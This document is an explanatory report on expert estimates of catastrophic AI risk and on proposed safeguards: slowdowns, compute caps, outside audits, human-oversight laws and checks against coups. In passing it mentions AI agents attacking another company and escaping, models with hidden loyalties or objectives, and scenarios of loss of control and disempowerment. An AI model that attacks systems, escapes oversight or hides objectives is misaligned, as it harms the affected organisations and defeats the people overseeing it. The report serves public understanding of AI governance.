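| Who | What has a chance of about 10% | When |
|---|---|---|
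| **Median AI researcher, 2024** | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No deadline |
| **Median expert on the forecasting panel, 2026** | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if progress is rapid |
| **Experts in the study of 24 risks, 2026** | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Within five years, without more safeguards |
| **Hubinger, 2026 (over 10%)** | Extinction | Within a decade |

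The study's estimate comes from NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*.

A pandemic that killed a billion people would count in the second and third rows, but not in the other two if societies recovered. A future in which people lived comfortably but could never again change how the world was run would count only in the first row. Even the adversarial collaboration would have left it out, because its definition covered only extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of the population or the economy. A dictatorship run with obedient AI is harder to classify, because a few people would still have power.

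Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, although the survey question had also included disempowerment. Subtracting the tournament's 3% for extinction from the researchers' 10% and calling the other 7% disempowerment would be just as misleading, because the figures come from different groups asked in different years, and only one group's question had a deadline.

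### How much weight do personal estimates deserve?

Hubinger's figure is his personal judgement. He knows more than most people about how AI companies train their models, but he has no past cases from which to estimate how likely superhuman AI is to kill everyone. People who think the danger is great are also more likely to choose his line of work.

Geoffrey Hinton also thinks a 10% chance within a decade is not unreasonable, but he told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times. The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark told CBS News that the chance of losing control within a few decades is well above 50%, but only if companies race without restrictions to build billions of superintelligent robots. Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, but gives no number in the remark quoted in *Top AI pioneers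 reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says today's AI is nowhere near matching people's general abilities.

Agreement among such estimates is weak evidence, because people in the field read each other's work and may settle on the same number. Kauk found an extreme case by asking 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was also 10%, but their answers varied much less than those of researchers, and 88% named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Nearly a fifth of the explanations mentioned experts, surveys or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the models were probably repeating what people had written.

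### Why nobody has a tested base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 100 centuries, so it is unlikely to do so in the next one. Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate a chance from few cases, says that if something has happened s times in n trials, then

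chance next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

For natural extinction, the rule gives 1/102, or about 1% per century, though the true figure may be much lower. For superhuman AI there have been no trials, so it gives 1/2, which reflects only ignorance.

Forecasters' estimates depend on what they compare AI to. Earlier technologies suggest a low risk, because none has wiped out humanity, while the history of more capable species often displacing others suggests a higher one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests of what AI can do and from expert assessments. Such tests can show that an AI system can break into a computer, but not how often this would lead to a permanent loss of human agency.

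Waiting won't settle the matter either, because survival would be only weak evidence and nobody would be left to compare forecasts after an extinction. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 0.1%. If humanity survives, someone who had trusted them equally should become only about 53% confident in the second forecaster, because both had expected survival.

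Shorter-term forecasts can show who understands AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. This is a reason to distrust their predictions of how soon AI will advance, but it is little evidence of whether a more capable AI would be dangerous.

The forecasts also depend on how forecasters expect people to respond. A commenter on Hanania's post suspects that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict AI. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. If low estimates partly assume that governments will act, they are a poor reason for governments to do nothing.

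## What would prevent each route, and what has been done so far?

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed different protections against each route. The table shows how far each protection had progressed by the end of November 2026.

| Route | Main measure | Weak point | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | Limits on how fast companies develop AI, with inspections | Companies or countries that refuse can overtake the rest | Voluntary delays only |
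| **Gradual delegation** | Laws that keep people in charge of certain decisions, and regular measurement of human influence | Human approval can become a formality | EU rules due from December 2027; no regular measurement |
| **Error** | Outside audits, incident reports and emergency plans | Companies choose their auditors and can withhold evidence | Some reporting laws; mostly voluntary audits |
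| **Crime and theft** | Staged access, customer checks and better security | Criminals can use stolen accounts or open-weight models | In use at leading companies, but uneven |
| **Seizure of power** | Shared access, published rules for AI behaviour and checks for hidden loyalties | A government can demand a model without those rules | Some published rules; experimental checks |
| **Military rivalry** | Agreements between states, with verification | Software is harder to inspect than missiles | A US–China hotline and talks, but no limits |

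### Slowing down together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the two insurers' game. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now.

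In September, Dario Amodei, who also signed, called for an actual slowdown. He argues for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on the grounds that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposes three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

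A slowdown achieves little unless somebody uses the time well. Amodei thinks this was a good objection to the six-month pause that Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and others called for in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He thinks today's models are well worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

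*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a possible law that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period on a trial basis. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams) reports that the law might require 60 to 90 days.

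At today's pace, a 14-day wait would make little difference. Adding it to a 90-day development cycle would reduce the number of models a company produced each year by about 13%. But a fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. If AI could build its successor in a day, a company could go through 365 generations a year with no wait, about 24 with a 14-day wait, and four with a 90-day wait. The rule would not limit how much more capable each generation was than the last, and older models could continue the research during the wait.

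### Do the pauses show that competition allows restraint?

OpenAI paused training on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Anthropic has postponed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks so that it can protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

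These pauses count against the claim that competition rules out all restraint, since a company can evidently give up some of its lead without collapsing. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, partly because rivals might not pause, but in November it accepted a delay that no rival had agreed to match.

They are much weaker evidence that companies would hold back for long. OpenAI acted only after its agents had attacked another company. The Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models after promising to moderate their pace. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei's proposal, reports that Anthropic has since paused general releases of new frontier models, and that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October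 and 18 November. Outsiders also can't tell how soon Anthropic would have started training without the delay. A better test would be whether Anthropic extended the delay after a competitor had overtaken it.

Amodei has a more hopeful explanation, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, competition for staff can strengthen safeguards. But this works best for practices that job applicants can see and care about, so a company that quietly cut its safety tests from six months to six weeks might lose no recruits.

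OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to agree that voluntary caution has limits. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

### How could anyone check an agreement?

The two insurers would find it easier to keep human review if an inspector could catch whoever cheated. An insurer that drops review alone gains $2 million a year, so cheating doesn't pay if

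chance of getting caught × fine > $2 million

A $10 million fine deters cheating only if the inspector catches more than one cheat in five, and a $1 million fine would not deter it even if the inspector caught every cheat.

Inspectors have been able to tell banned weapons from permitted ones. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had two missiles that looked alike from outside, the SS-20 and the SS-25, and a treaty with the United States banned only the SS-20. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. The same chips can train a model to design medicines or plan cyberattacks, and researchers can't yet identify a model's dangerous abilities from its weights in a way that all experts would accept. AI also changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate, and private companies lead its development.

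Aguirre would have inspectors measure computing power instead. Governments would require companies to report how much they use, then set hard caps on both training and running AI models. Since only a few companies make the specialised chips, they could build the limits into the hardware. This is probably the most practical way to verify a slowdown, but a fixed cap would weaken as researchers found more efficient methods. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, after five years a company could do under the cap what would once have taken 32 times as much computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and companies would have a growing reason to resist.

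Rival states could start with confidence-building measures, an easier step that Fujimoto and Benz recommend. These measures reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation, without limiting anyone's weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and hold talks on AI. A hotline could help a government explain that an AI agent had escaped by accident and was not an attack, but it would not slow an AI race.

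A stronger agreement looks distant. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newsletter also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. That criticism has some merit because, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains, Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment while asking it to cooperate on safety. He would answer that democracies can safely slow down only if they keep their lead. China might be more willing to negotiate if it got better access to chips in return for limiting its own AI, but that would shrink the democracies' lead.

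### Keeping people in charge of decisions

Slowing AI development would give institutions time to adapt, but people could still hand over too many decisions to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, proposes that governments should require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI systems' right to own assets. A country might decide, for example, that only a person may order a bombing, stop someone's benefits or dismiss a judge. To have real control, that person would need the freedom to refuse and enough time to understand the case. An officer who approves a target every 20 seconds does not have enough time.

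The more time and money organisations could save by ignoring such a rule, the harder they will look for a way around it. A country that keeps the rule may also lose economic power to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose monitoring AI's influence, partly by counting its share of national income separately. Economists usually divide that income between labour and capital, so they count profits from an AI system that makes its own investments the same way as profits from a machine that a person directs. Kulveit and colleagues would also record how many major company decisions AI mostly makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, and how much popular culture it produces. In politics, they would track how complicated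 laws become, since people can hardly challenge laws they don't understand. Like Anthropic's index of Claude's work, these figures would measure delegation rather than lost control, so they would be most useful alongside tests of whether people can still do the work.

Some of their other proposals would give people more influence instead of limiting AI. One is an AI delegate that represents its user's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for a person to follow. This could help a tenant negotiate with a landlord's AI, as long as the tenant could tell whether the delegate was acting in the tenant's interests.

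### Catching mistakes before they spread

Developers already know how to prevent many errors. Bengio and colleagues write in the *Singapore Consensus* that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. One such method is "least privilege", which means giving an AI agent only the access its task requires. For example, a hospital would not let an agent that orders supplies change prescriptions.

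Outside auditors can look for errors that a company's own staff have missed or grown used to. In October 2026 Anthropic gave office space to six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions, which METR may question in public.

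The arrangement's weakness showed within a month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is reasonable, since publishing the details might make the race worse, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument. Bank supervisors face a similar problem and read confidential records on the public's behalf. A government agency could do the same for AI.

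Auditors also need to be able to give bad news. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they examine. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, and one who embarrasses a company may not be invited back. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law while revealing little, and that nobody has explained how to prevent this.

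Incident reports help other companies learn from a mistake. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, led Anthropic to search its own records. Emergency plans are for mistakes that happen anyway. A developer could give someone the authority to stop any test at any hour, and a water company could keep enough trained staff to run the pumps by hand. Bengio and colleagues now give this kind of resilience the same prominence as risk assessment, safe design and control, because attempts to prevent harm have often failed.

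### Keeping criminals and thieves out

Under staged access, a developer first gives a powerful model to people who can use it to strengthen defences, and later offers it to everyone else, perhaps without its most dangerous abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after American officials decided its capabilities were like those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's models. Developers can also check who their customers are, as banks do. Checks at sign-up would not stop an attacker who steals a customer's access, so the developer also has to watch for unusual use.

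Some of the best barriers don't depend on the AI. Bengio and colleagues recommend that companies around the world screen orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone who got dangerous instructions from any model or a textbook. The screening has to be nearly universal, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders.

Developers need to build safeguards into open-weight models before releasing them. They can leave dangerous material, such as methods for making viruses more infectious, out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues consider this the hardest safeguard for users to remove, because the model never learned the material. But filtering can't easily remove the ability to break into computers without removing the ability to write and repair software.

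Closed models need protection from theft. Anthropic wants to use part of its six-week delay for this, and has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems so far, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The total doesn't measure their severity, but it is better to fix them before the model exists than afterwards.

### Making a coup harder

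Tom Davidson and his co-authors, who described how AI could help a small group seize power, recommend that several independent institutions have access to the most capable AI. If a president's office used a powerful model to draft emergency laws, for instance, legislators and judges could use an equally good one to check them for abuses. Without it, they might not be able to review the laws as fast as the president signed them.

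Developers can also publish the rules they train their models to follow. Anthropic wrote in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anyone can test whether a model follows a published rule, for example by giving it orders from an imaginary president. But the model an army uses may follow different rules from the public one, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how strongly a government may object to a supplier's limits.

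Published rules would not reveal a hidden loyalty, so auditors have to look for it. The 2025 exercise with a hidden objective suggests that auditors who can only chat with a model may miss a loyalty that better-equipped ones would find. Auditors would also have to repeat the search after every update and check that the army or ministry was running the version they had examined.

### Laws and promises

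Most of these measures are still voluntary. The next table compares three laws with two political agreements.

| | Binding? | What it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Yes | Makers of the most capable models must assess serious risks, report incidents and protect their models | Excludes military and national security uses |
| **California's SB 53** | Yes | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Sets no limit on capability or pace |
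| **New York's RAISE Act** | Yes, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Small fines |
| **White House accord** | No | Internal controls, outside evaluation and oversight by company boards | No penalties or common standard |
| **US–China dialogue** | No | Talks and an incident hotline | No limits or inspections |

The EU AI Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to override it and know about automation bias. But the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

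The size of a law's penalties matters as much as its wording. The EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, an amount the same company makes in sales in about ten minutes. A fine that small might embarrass the company, but it would not outweigh the advantage of releasing a model a month early.

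President Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. The signatories promised to work with outside evaluators, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company could pass a different test.

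American states have gone further than Congress. California and New York have laws, and Illinois legislators have taken up a bill, SB 315. Some politicians want a single federal law to replace state rules, which would be simpler for companies but could be weaker. Amodei argues that a federal law should set a minimum and let states do more, and that obeying it should not protect a careless company from lawsuits. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a federal law, but Trump could veto it.

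Governments can sometimes act without a new law. Fortune reports that Anthropic, a leading AI company, suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls. This limit applied regardless of what Anthropic's competitors did.

### Does keeping AI from criminals give a few people too much power?

The same export controls could let a president keep the best AI from political opponents. If only three companies and one government can use the most capable models, terrorists are less likely to get one, but few others could match the power of anyone who controls those four. Publishing the weights prevents exclusive access, but then nobody can take the model away from a criminal.

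A middle option is to let a limited number of organisations hold the weights. Suppose each holder has an independent 1% chance each year of having its copy stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1% with one holder, about 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Ten holders who answered to different people would make it much harder for one group to keep a secret advantage. Another 90 would probably add less protection against a coup than the first ten, but much more risk of theft. Most people who need to check a government, such as journalists and opposition politicians, could use a model on a supplier's servers without holding a copy. They would want several suppliers, so that no single company or minister could cut them off.

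People who propose restrictions may also benefit from them. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to the software developer Simon Willison. That crackdown would still help a company that sells closed models. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei's plan lets established companies write the rules and does nothing to keep the officials who enforce them honest. His complaint about officials is a good reason to let courts review every restriction and to give each one an expiry date, but a weaker reason to have no restrictions, because criminals and careless companies would remain a threat.

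The best compromise may depend on the danger. If a model can find flaws in software, its developer could delay publishing the weights until defenders had fixed the worst ones. Waiting would help much less with a model that could design a new disease, because human bodies can't be updated like software. Developers could leave that knowledge out of open-weight models and give it only to approved laboratories. An opposition party could still use the open models to examine the government's budget, since that work doesn't require knowing how to make a virus.
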